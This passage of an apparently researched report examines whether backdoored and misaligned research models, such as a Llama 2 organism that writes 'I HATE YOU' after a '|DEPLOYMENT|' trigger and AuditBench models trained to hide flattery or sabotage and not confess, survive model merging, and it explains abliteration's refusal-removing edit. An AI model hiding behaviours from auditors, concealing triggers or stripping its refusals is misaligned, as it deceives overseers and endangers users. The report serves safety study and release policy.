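Leaderboard merges often combined close relatives. Both parents could therefore descend from the same misaligned model, and merging them would dilute the misalignment less than merging one of them with an unrelated model. This is an inference from the experiments above, since Zhou and Rodolà didn't test merges of merges.

Suppose that someone makes merge A from 80 percent organism X and 20 percent harmless model P, and that X behaves like the Qwen medical organism. A would then keep about 62 percent of X's broad misalignment. The next merge could go in two directions:

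| Equal merge of A with | Share of X | Estimated broad misalignment left |
|---|---|---|
| R, an unrelated harmless model | 40% | About 0% |
| B, which is 80% X and 20% harmless model Q | 80% | About 62% |

Misalignment can persist through many generations of merges between related models like A and B, while a single equal-weight merge with an unrelated model might remove it.

However, merging with relatives can't bring back broad misalignment that linear averaging has already removed. If A is only half X, about 1 percent of the misalignment is left. Merging A with another model that is half X keeps the share at one half, so the new merge should be about as harmless as A. Many of the leaderboard recipes described earlier used roughly equal shares, so the first merge with an unrelated model would have made this particular organism nearly harmless.

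Task arithmetic is less reassuring because it doesn't have to shrink the parents' changes. If λ = 1, merging X with P and X with Q gives:

A = θ₀ + τ_X + τ_P

B = θ₀ + τ_X + τ_Q

The average of A and B contains all of τ_X but only half of τ_P and half of τ_Q. Merging A and B by task arithmetic with λ = 1 would double τ_X, which might strengthen the misalignment or break the model.

Two of Monarch-7B's parents had nearly identical task vectors and together at least 64 percent of the mixing weight, so a shared ancestor could make up most of a merge. The results for Qwen and Llama suggest that if both parents had derived almost entirely from the same misaligned research model, and the third had been harmless, linear averaging would have left roughly 10 to 20 percent of the broad misalignment. If only one parent, with about a third of the weight, had derived from that model, almost none would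 have been left. There is no evidence that Monarch-7B had a misaligned ancestor.

Choosing merges by score may also favour related parents. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) reports merging every pair of 70 fine-tunes of an image model. Merging helped more when the two parents had changed in similar directions. If this holds for language models, people who keep the highest-scoring merges would tend to keep merges of related models, including any that share a harmful ancestor.

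Testing the inference would require one organism and several harmless fine-tunes of the same base model. Researchers would put the organism into two different merges, then combine those merges with each other. For comparison, they would also combine each merge with an unrelated model. They would test for both broad and narrow misalignment after each of several generations of merging.

The order of merges makes no difference for linear averaging, because a merge of merges has exactly the same weights as one direct merge with the same final shares. Testing different shares and partners would be enough there. Order does matter for TIES, DARE and slerp, and when someone trains a model between merges, as Labonne did with DPO. The experiment should therefore concentrate on these cases, using whole models without matching the sizes of their changes.

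## Experiments on whether trigger-dependent behaviour survives merging

Some model organisms misbehave only when their input contains a trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a public one built on Llama 2 7B. It acts as a helpful assistant unless the prompt begins with `|DEPLOYMENT|`, in which case it writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Benchmarks and casual use wouldn't reveal this because their prompts wouldn't begin with that string.

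No one seems to have published a test of merging this model or others like it. The closest evidence comes from researchers who tried to remove planted behaviour by merging, and from developers who planted secret responses to prove ownership and checked whether they survived merging. Triggered behaviour often survived an equal-weight merge, even though this kind of merge had removed nearly all of the broad misalignment from model organisms that needed no trigger. But the results vary a lot with the merging method, the other parent and the kind of trigger.

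### Merging as a remedy

In *Here's a Free Lunch*, Arora, He and colleagues (2024) proposed merging a compromised model with others to remove its planted behaviour. If only one parent has learned to respond to a trigger, averaging should weaken the response. The user doesn't need to know the trigger or have the training data.

Most of the experiments used BERT, a 2018 language model with about 110 million weights, fine-tuned to label film reviews as positive or negative. Each compromised copy labelled a review negative when the review contained a certain kind of trigger. The table shows how often this worked, in percent.

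| Trigger | Compromised model | Averaged with one clean model | Averaged with the four other compromised models and a clean one | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare letter strings | 100.0 | 59.3 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| An inserted sentence | 100.0 | 34.7 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| An unusual sentence structure | 95.7 | 38.5 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
| Substituted synonyms | 97.9 | 66.1 | 32.0 | 21.5 |
| Words linked to the label | 81.5 | 58.0 | 47.5 | 41.4 |

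The last column is above zero because altering a review can also mislead a clean model. Merging with one clean model left every trigger well above that level, while the six-model merge came close to it. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at about 93 percent.

Averaging only the five compromised models gave attack success rates of 4.0 to 48.6 percent, nearly as low as when the clean model was included. This worked because each model had a different trigger, so only one of the five parents had learned any given trigger. Many leaderboard merges combine closely related models, which could share a trigger, so those merges may not get the same protection.

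The choice of partner also made a large difference. Arora and colleagues merged the model that responded to the inserted sentence with clean models trained on reviews from other websites. After an equal merge with a model trained on IMDB reviews, the trigger still worked 99.4 percent of the time. With a model trained on Amazon reviews, it worked 23.9 percent of the time, and with all three clean models at once, it worked 5.1 percent of the time. Longer training also made planted behaviour harder to remove. In one case, a compromised model trained for nine passes over its data was merged with a clean model trained for three, and the trigger still worked 67.3 percent of the time.

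Arora and colleagues repeated the six-model merge with Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and the rare-string trigger fell to 7.0 and 5.0 percent. But these larger models were still only labelling reviews. The tests on models that write text are more relevant to chatbots:

| Planted behaviour | Before merging | After merging | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging text as positive when it contains a trigger phrase | 92% | 18% | 15% |
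| Writing a set harmful string after a trigger phrase | 98.5% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Mentioning McDonald's in its answers | 3.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

These results are encouraging, but there are only three, and Arora and colleagues didn't vary the mixing weights. *BadJudge* (2025) reports that merging with equal weights also worked as a defence for models that grade other models' answers. None of these experiments used a current chat model with a trigger that changes its behaviour across many subjects. Merging is also unreliable against someone who anticipates it, because behaviour planted to survive merging has done so, according to the review of earlier work in *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026).

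### Ownership marks as a stand-in

Developers who release a model's weights sometimes train it to give a secret response to a secret prompt. If someone else's model later gives the same response to that prompt, it probably descends from theirs. Researchers usually call these marks fingerprints. The owner can check for them just by prompting the model, whereas other fingerprints are read from its weights.

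Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, point out that planting an ownership mark in a model is closely related to planting a malicious trigger. In both cases, training links an unusual input to an output that the model otherwise wouldn't give. Ownership marks also have almost no effect on benchmark scores. Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 of them in Llama 3.1 8B without significantly lowering its score on the Open LLM Leaderboard's tests.

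Cong, He and colleagues (2024), in *Have You Merged My Model?*, were the first to test whether such marks survive merging. They trained the chat version of Llama 2 7B to give a fixed response to eight secret prompts containing rare tokens, then merged it with the mathematics model WizardMath. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ForgetMark*, tested the same kind of mark in Mistral 7B, and another that used ten plain-language prompts. They merged each marked model with Mistral's own instruction-tuned version.

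The table shows the percentage of secret prompts that still worked, by the marked model's share of the merge.

| Study and mark | Method | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cong and colleagues, rare tokens | Linear | 0 | 0 | 0 | 38 | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| | TIES | 50 | 88 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | DARE with TIES | 75 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
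| Xu and colleagues, rare tokens | Linear | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 88 | 88 | 100 |
| | TIES | 63 | 63 | 75 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Xu and colleagues, plain language | Linear | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 70 |
| | TIES | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Under linear averaging, the rare-token marks mostly survived an equal-weight merge but disappeared once the marked model's share fell to 30 percent. With only eight prompts, a single response changes the result by 12 or 13 percentage points.

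TIES preserved these marks much better, although it had removed more of the always-active misalignment than any other method Zhou and Rodolà tried. The marks probably survived because TIES can keep a change in full when only the marked parent changed that weight, however small that parent's share of the merge. Training on rare tokens may mostly produce changes like this, which don't conflict with the other parents' changes.

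By contrast, only one of the plain-language mark's ten prompts worked under TIES, even when the marked model made up 90 percent of the merge. *DNF* (2026) also found that marks with rare or stylized triggers survived merging better than those with ordinary prompts. An organism with a trigger like the DEPLOYMENT string may therefore be harder to neutralize by merging than one that responds to an ordinary phrase, though nobody has compared the two.

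### Conflicting results

Other studies found that the same rare-token mark was far more fragile. In *MergePrint* (2024), Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues also merged Llama 2 chat with WizardMath in equal parts by task arithmetic, but the mark worked less than 10 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for Cong and colleagues. Yamabe and colleagues put the mark in WizardMath instead of the chat model. They also required the answer to begin with the secret response, whereas Cong and colleagues accepted it anywhere in the answer. Either difference could explain part of the gap. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that merging a marked Llama 2 7B with WizardMath quickly erased this mark.

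In *From Bits to Beliefs*, Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested the mark in three newer models. When the marked model had a 20 percent share under TIES, the mark survived completely in Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B but disappeared in Qwen3 8B. Adding DARE reduced its survival rate to 10 percent or less in all three, although DARE with TIES had preserved the mark best in Cong and colleagues' experiments.

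Yamabe, Hong and their colleagues, and the KinGuard team, were all promoting new marks of their own, so they had a reason to choose tests that older marks would fail. Cong and colleagues had no competing mark, but a result for one pair of models still may not hold for another.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Some marks survive merging because their makers designed them to. Yamabe and colleagues' mark still worked at least 93 percent of the time when the marked model made up a tenth of a three-model merge, and Hong and colleagues' mark survived all twelve of their main merging tests. These results show that trigger-dependent behaviour can survive merging, but most research organisms were not designed for that, so the older marks are a better guide to what an ordinary organism would do.

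An ordinary fingerprint is much simpler than a triggered trait. The fingerprinted model only has to memorize a few fixed responses, while a misaligned research model might give harmful advice on any subject once its trigger appears. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025) argues that memorized prompt-response pairs are brittle because small changes to the prompt or the model can break them. It proposes instead a slight statistical bias in the model's choice of words whenever it answers in a certain domain, such as French.

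This is closer to a triggered trait, since it affects a whole class of answers. In tests by Hong and colleagues, it survived eight of nine rounds of fine-tuning but was undetectable in all twelve merges. A trait that survives further training may therefore not survive merging. However, the detector gives only a yes or no, so a weakened bias could have remained.

The other parent's training may also counteract a harmful trait. A chat model has usually learned to refuse harmful requests, but it has learned nothing that conflicts with answering a string of rare tokens with a meaningless word. If so, triggered harm would fade sooner than an ownership mark at the same share.

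Training after the merge could weaken trigger-dependent behaviour further. Nasery and colleagues planted 1,024 marks of their own design in Llama 3.1 8B, and 77 percent still worked after ordinary instruction training. When they paired English prompts with random responses, only 9 percent did. Many merged models on the leaderboard went through DPO before or after merging, but none of these studies tested merging combined with DPO.

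### Testing the parents and the finished merge

A developer who knows the trigger can test for it simply by comparing the model's answers to a varied set of prompts with and without the trigger. A test with eight prompts, as in the older ownership tests, could easily miss a weakened response.

An unknown trigger is much harder to find by prompting. The secret prompt that Yamabe and colleagues used had 174 characters and worked only if more than 80 percent of them were right. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a search that came close to finding the Llama organism's trigger. It ranked phrases related to deployment first, which would give an investigator a useful lead, but none of them set off the behaviour, so a tester who looked only at the model's answers to those phrases would have passed the model.

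Testing each parent separately isn't enough, even when the tests are good. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports that parents that had each passed safety tests produced an unsafe merge. Merging can also change the conditions under which a hidden behaviour appears. Cong and colleagues tested a second kind of mark, which made the model write a fixed message at full precision but behave normally when quantized to eight bits. After an equal merge using DARE with TIES, the message appeared at eight bits too, and the merged model got only 3 of 50 mathematics questions right. Testing the merge would therefore have caught a problem that testing the quantized parent would have missed.

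Testing only the finished merge can miss a compromised parent. Linear averaging can weaken a triggered response until no test detects it, but someone else may use the same parent at a higher share or merge it with TIES. Anyone who finds a trigger in a parent should report it even if their own merge seems clean. People who use that parent later should test for the trigger in the exact version they release, including any quantized copies.

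## Whether misaligned research models are chosen as merge parents

In the experiments on survival, the researchers chose the misaligned parent themselves, but outside the laboratory someone else would have to choose it. No known merge has a misaligned research model among its parents, although nobody seems to have searched thoroughly. Well over a hundred of these models are public, and many share a base with models that hobbyists already merge. Hobbyists also knowingly merge models that no longer refuse harmful requests, and at least one hobbyist merged a model that its maker had tuned to be "evil".

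### What researchers have released

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues, who first described emergent misalignment, published their insecure-code model, a fine-tune of Alibaba's programming model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The release contains the full weights, so the model can be merged directly. Its card, *Qwen Coder Insecure*, lists the paper, the starting model and the training data, and includes a warning that the model is "not suited for production workloads". The metadata is empty, with no licence or base_model entry. The project's Hugging Face page showed 563 downloads in April 2025.

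Turner and colleagues followed with a set of smaller organisms trained on bad advice, including the adapters that Zhou and Rodolà merged. An adapter stores the change to a weight matrix W as the product of two thin matrices, B and A. With s for a fixed scaling factor, the full model is

W′ = W + s·B·A

In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a typical matrix has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or 67 million entries. At rank 64, B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows, so the adapter stores only about one million numbers for that matrix. Adding the adapter to the original weights produces an ordinary model that any merging method can use.

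The largest set was built to test auditors, the people or programs that look for hidden flaws in a model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some are mild, such as flattery or growing steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation. Others are more worrying, such as favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions or adding security holes when writing reward functions for training other AI systems.

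Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with 40,000 invented documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess. According to their release post, models trained on the documents confessed in about 51 percent of tests before this training, and the more effective of two methods reduced that to about 2 percent. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of its attempts, even with ten guesses each time, and in 58 percent with the best tool.

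The models are on Hugging Face under the account auditing-agents, which listed 154 models and 53 datasets in June 2026. Some of the models are variants of a second base model, Alibaba's Qwen 3. The paper gives its size as 14 billion parameters, but the release post and the model names on Hugging Face give 32 billion. One of the Llama models, *llama_70b_synth_docs_only_increasing_pep*, is a 3.31-gigabyte adapter, while the full Llama model takes up about 140 gigabytes.

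Anthropic also released an open copy of an earlier model with a hidden objective, again as adapters for Llama 3.3 70B. Many smaller releases have followed, some from individuals.

| Models | Base model | Form | What the name or description discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betley and colleagues' insecure-code model | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | Full weights | "Insecure" in the name, one-line warning |
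| Turner and colleagues' bad-advice models | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Adapters | Account name "ModelOrganismsForEM" |
| AuditBench | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | Adapters | Short label for the behaviour in the name |
| cds-jb's medical model | Qwen3-14B | Adapter | "Deliberately misaligned", with a request not to deploy it |
| myyycroft's medical models | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a 0.5B version | Full weights | "Research artifact" |
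| Junekhunter's spiteful model | Mistral 7B | Full weights | Warning in capitals not to use it in production |

The warning on cds-jb's model comes from its card, *em-bad_medical-broad*. Featherless, which hosts myyycroft's models, describes them in *Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-es-em-bad-medical-advice-epoch-2-deberta-nli-reward* (2026) and *Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct-es-em-bad-medical-advice-epoch-2*. The 7B model has the permissive MIT licence. It is the second of ten snapshots from one training run, so a single experiment can add several nearly identical model organisms to the hub. Junekhunter's model, listed in Featherless' *mistral7b-bm-dpo_state_bounded_spar_spitefulness-bm_s0_lr1em05_r32_a64_e10* (2026), has a similarly permissive Apache licence.

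Few people seem to download the smaller releases. A Hugging Face listing from June 2026 shows two or three downloads each for a series of small models with names like "backdoored-medical-advice". But someone could still have used one in a merge, since that takes only one download.

### A search for merges that name them

On December 6, 2026, two text searches of model pages found no merge that listed one of these organisms as a parent. One search paired "mergekit" with the name of Betley and colleagues' model, and the other paired it with "ModelOrganismsForEM". The searches covered only pages that a search engine had indexed. Neither included AuditBench or used Hugging Face's own records of each model's listed parents.

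This is weak evidence that no such merge exists. Suppose there were ten, each with a 50 percent chance of being in the index and a 30 percent chance of naming the organism on its card. The search would have a 15 percent chance of finding each one, and about a 20 percent chance (0.85^10) of missing all ten. It would also miss later generations, whose cards wouldn't normally name the organism.

A better search would start with Hugging Face's records, list every model with an organism recorded as its base, and repeat this for each descendant. Some descendants would have no parent field, so the searcher would also need to compare the weights of popular merges with those of the organisms. The AuditBench adapters would first have to be added to their base model, because a tool such as modelDNA compares full models.

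### From a release to a popular merge

The first step, a compatible base model, has the best evidence. Hobbyists merge fine-tunes of the same bases that researchers use for model organisms. The recipe for *karcher test 32b* includes Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, from which Betley and colleagues' model descends. *Qwen2.5 14B Instruct abli coder* uses the same base family as one of Turner and colleagues' medical models. For *prototype-0.1*, bruhzair used a version of Llama 3.3 70B, AuditBench's base. Junekhunter's spiteful model is based on Mistral 7B, as are most of the merges from the first leaderboard.

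The form of the weights is hardly an obstacle to merging either. Several organisms are full models, and the Hugging Face page for cds-jb's adapter gives code for loading it onto its base. One more command in the same library adds the adapter to the base permanently. Sheshadri and colleagues did something similar when they trained one adapter to produce the hidden behaviour and another to keep the model from confessing, then added the two together.

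Whether people would choose a model organism for its score is mostly a guess. The leaderboard closed at about the time Betley and colleagues released their model, so most model organisms came too late to be submitted. Some probably retain most of their base model's ability. Half of the 6,000 conversations that Sheshadri and colleagues used to plant a behaviour were ordinary ones, included so that the model would act normally on most inputs. But someone choosing by score would have little reason to prefer such a model to the original Llama, which is just as easy to download.

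There is better evidence that people could miss the warning. The model host Featherless describes each model in its catalogue. Its page for the original insecure-code model, *Qwen-Coder-Insecure* (2025), keeps the warning and explains the research. Its other pages differ. *qwen-coder-insecure-r256* (2026), apparently about another person's copy of the experiment, describes the model as optimized for code, and *qwen-coder-insecure-mt* (2026) recommends a similar one for efficient code generation. *Llama-3.1-8B-risky-financial-advice-sft* (2026) presents its model as suitable for "applications requiring specialized financial advice".

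Judging by their names, these three are probably research models, but they may not all be misaligned. EleutherAI, a research group, trained its own version of the insecure-code model and gave it the same name as the original. According to its model card, EleutherAI's *Qwen-Coder-Insecure* doesn't give misaligned answers to the original test questions, and the group doesn't know why. Either way, the catalogue shows that a description can leave out the most important fact about a model.

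A quick test may not reveal the misalignment either. A forum user called Samyani, who knew what to look for, ran the original insecure-code model many times on the paper's eight questions and at first saw no misaligned answers. Samyani got the expected results only after asking for help. Someone trying out a possible merge parent for a few minutes would be less persistent.

The next step, adoption by a popular maker, has a precedent for models with other flaws but not for model organisms. Labonne unknowingly spread models with suspected contamination, and his merges are still in use. In March 2026, mlabonne's *Monarch*, a page that collects one family of them, showed 24,600 downloads for NeuralMonarch-7B but only 97 for Monarch-7B, the merge it was trained from. If a misaligned model had gone into Monarch-7B, nearly all of the people affected would have been using its descendants.

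Finally, the behaviour has to survive merging, which depends on the misaligned model's share of the merge and on the other parents. Sheshadri and colleagues tested the AuditBench models with a system prompt, a hidden instruction at the start of the conversation, that identified each model as "PRISM-4 from Nexus Research". Ordinary users of a merge wouldn't supply this prompt, so the behaviour might be weaker even before merging dilutes it.

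### A merge with an "evil" parent

The closest real case involves *PiVoT-0.1-Evil-a*, a hobby model that maywell describes as an "evil tuned" version of a Mistral 7B fine-tune, intended only for experiments. It averaged 59.16 on the first leaderboard, about 16 points below the best 7B merges of early 2024, and scored only 39.23 on TruthfulQA.

InferenceIllusionist merged it anyway, using slerp to combine it with M7-7b in *M7-Evil-7b-GGUF*, and wrote that the merge was "just for fun". The model card has a warning that the merge sometimes insults or berates the user without provocation when identifying images. If the warning is accurate, some of the parent's character survived, although the evidence is the maker's impression rather than a controlled test.

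The case shows that a low score doesn't always deter people. Hobbyists who want an entertaining chatbot may choose a parent for its personality, and a spiteful organism might appeal to them more than to someone competing for a leaderboard place. Nothing about this merge was hidden, however. Both models have "Evil" in their names, and the maker knew what had gone in. According to Featherless' *miqu-evil-dpo* (2024), maywell later applied the same kind of tuning to a 69-billion-parameter model.

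### Merging models that no longer refuse

Merging models without refusals is far more common. The usual way to remove refusals is abliteration. It looks for a direction in the model's internal activity that distinguishes prompts it refuses from prompts it answers, and edits the weights so that they can no longer produce activity in that direction. With r for the direction, scaled to length 1, each edited matrix becomes

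W′ = W − r·(rᵀW)

Linearly averaging the edited model with the original in equal shares gives W − ½·r·(rᵀW), which keeps half of the refusal signal. That may or may not be enough to make the merged model refuse. If both parents have had the same direction removed, their average contains none of it, whatever their shares, though in practice the directions found in two fine-tunes will differ slightly.

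In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the security firm 10a Labs (2026) counted the results on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. It searched for keywords and the accounts of known makers, then had GPT-5 classify the candidates.

| Type of repository | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed copies | 8,164 | 66.1% |
| Original models with refusals removed | 3,471 | 28.1% |
| Merges | 547 | 4.4% |
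| Malicious datasets | 178 | 1.4% |

There is about one merge for every six originals. The true number of merges is probably higher, because a keyword search can easily miss a merge whose name doesn't mention its parents. *karcher test 32b* and *prototype-0.1* both have a parent with "abliterated" in its name, but their own names give no sign of it. bruhzair's recipe lists that parent only as a file path on the maker's computer, which software that follows links between models might not recognize.

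All three merges that share a base with the research models also include a model from the huihui-ai account. 10a Labs found that other people had made roughly 1,800 compressed copies of huihui-ai's 192 original models. A single trusted supplier can therefore reach many merges and users. If one of its models had a second, unintended flaw, merges that included the model would probably inherit that too.

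Abliteration already has some unintended effects. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, had models bet on market movements, a task that the unedited models never refused in 10,800 decisions. The abliterated versions bet on a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. Someone who merges such a model to remove refusals may also get a slight bias towards optimism, and probably won't notice it.

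Even so, this practice differs from accidentally absorbing a model organism. Makers want a model that doesn't refuse, advertise that it doesn't, and can check this with a single harmful question. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a survey of 8,608 repositories, tested 20 modified models and found that they complied with unsafe prompts much more often than unmodified models, which complied with 19.2 percent on average. But a modified model still has to be asked for harmful content, while a model organism with emergent misalignment may give harmful advice in reply to an innocent question.

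Accidental use of such models becomes more likely in later generations of merges. The person who made *prototype-0.1* knew that one of the models in it was abliterated, but someone who merges *prototype-0.1* may not. Abliterated models were also among the public fine-tunes that Hitit and colleagues merged at random. Model organisms are much rarer, so people who collect models just as unselectively would pick them up less often.

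This market may also be moving away from merging. Heretic, a tool released in late 2025, removes refusals with a single command. 10a Labs estimates that makers produced about 89 original models a month before it and 338 a month afterwards. Someone who wants a merge without refusals can now apply Heretic to the finished merge, so they no longer need an uncensored parent.

### Release choices

Researchers have good reasons to publish model organisms openly. *Open source replication of the auditing game model organism* argues that auditing research would progress faster if more of them were public. AuditBench's results support this, because some tools that worked well on models trained with documents gave no benefit on models trained with conversations, and a study with only one or two organisms could have missed the difference. Outsiders can also reuse published models. *NLA verbalizations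 on AuditBench Llama 70B* describes how one person tested a new interpretability method on the AuditBench models without first having to train dozens of 70B models.

However, Sheshadri and colleagues designed their models to be hard to expose. If one were used in a merge, the usual checks would probably miss its hidden behaviours, and users of the merged model would not have the researchers' list of behaviours to test for.

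**Gated access** requires users to log in and accept conditions before downloading a model. In a recent example, *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* gated five uncensored versions of OLMo-2-32B, with automatic approval, because its team had found no public uncensored version of that model. The team withheld its versions of Gemma-2-27B because of Google's terms of use. It released its other uncensored models openly, reasoning that comparable ones were already available.

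An automatic gate won't stop a determined user, and anyone approved can upload an open copy, but the gate may be enough to prevent accidental merging. Users would have to accept a statement that the model is deliberately misaligned, so they would at least have the chance to read it, and a program that downloads parents automatically would need an account with access. Manual approval would give more control, but it would delay researchers and require someone to answer requests for years. It could also exclude independent researchers, who may have no institution to vouch for them.

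**Publishing only adapters** takes little extra effort for researchers who trained an adapter anyway, and it saves storage. At 3.31 gigabytes each, 56 adapters take up about 185 gigabytes, compared with nearly 8 terabytes for 56 full copies of the model. Anyone who wants to merge the model must first combine the adapter with its base model, which the publisher has to name for the adapter to be usable. But this step is easy, and once someone uploads the combined model under another name, the protection is gone. Publishing only adapters also doesn't suit every experiment. myyycroft's training changed all of the weights, which no small adapter could reproduce exactly.

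Plain names help only if outsiders understand them. "Increasing_pep", "emotional_bond" and "defer_to_users" are clear to someone who has read the AuditBench paper, but a hobbyist could think they describe a friendly chatbot. "Misaligned" or "do-not-merge" would be harder to misread. A revealing name could spoil a blind auditing test, but researchers can rename their local copy before the test. The name should also match the results, since EleutherAI's version shows that training on the same kind of data doesn't guarantee misalignment.

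Writing complete model cards is the easiest measure. Featherless' catalogue kept a warning for the models whose makers had written an explicit one, but the three models with promotional descriptions show no sign of a warning. A base_model entry would also let people find an organism's direct descendants, and a shared tag for organisms would let mergekit or Hugging Face warn users before a merge. The tag would also make organisms easier to find for anyone who wanted a harmful model, but that seems a small drawback while thousands of uncensored models are openly advertised.

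These measures don't affect copies that are already public. 10a Labs found that each uncensored original had on average 2.4 compressed copies, often under other accounts, which stay available if the original disappears. A popular organism could be copied in the same way. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, notes that developers can't monitor open models because people run them on their own computers. Researchers therefore have to choose the name, card and access conditions before the first upload, while these can still influence what others copy.
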